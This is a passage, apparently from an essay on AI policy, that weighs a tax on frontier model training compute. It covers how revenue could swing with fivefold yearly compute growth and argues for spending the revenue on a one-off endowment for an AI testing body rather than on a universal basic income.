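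Even a low rate would need regular adjustment. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. If that growth continued at the same tax rate, a $10 million bill would grow to $1.25 billion in three years. Revenue could also drop suddenly if developers delayed their next large runs or found ways to train with less data.

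Sammet and Wale hoped to fund social programmes, including a universal basic income, but people could not rely on a basic income if its funding shrank as the tax succeeded. The revenue would be better spent on large one-off payments, such as the $1.25 billion endowment that a testing body with a $50 million budget would need. In the ten-run example, one year of tax at $500 million per run would raise twice that amount. The government could then raise the tax to any level without cutting the testing body's income.
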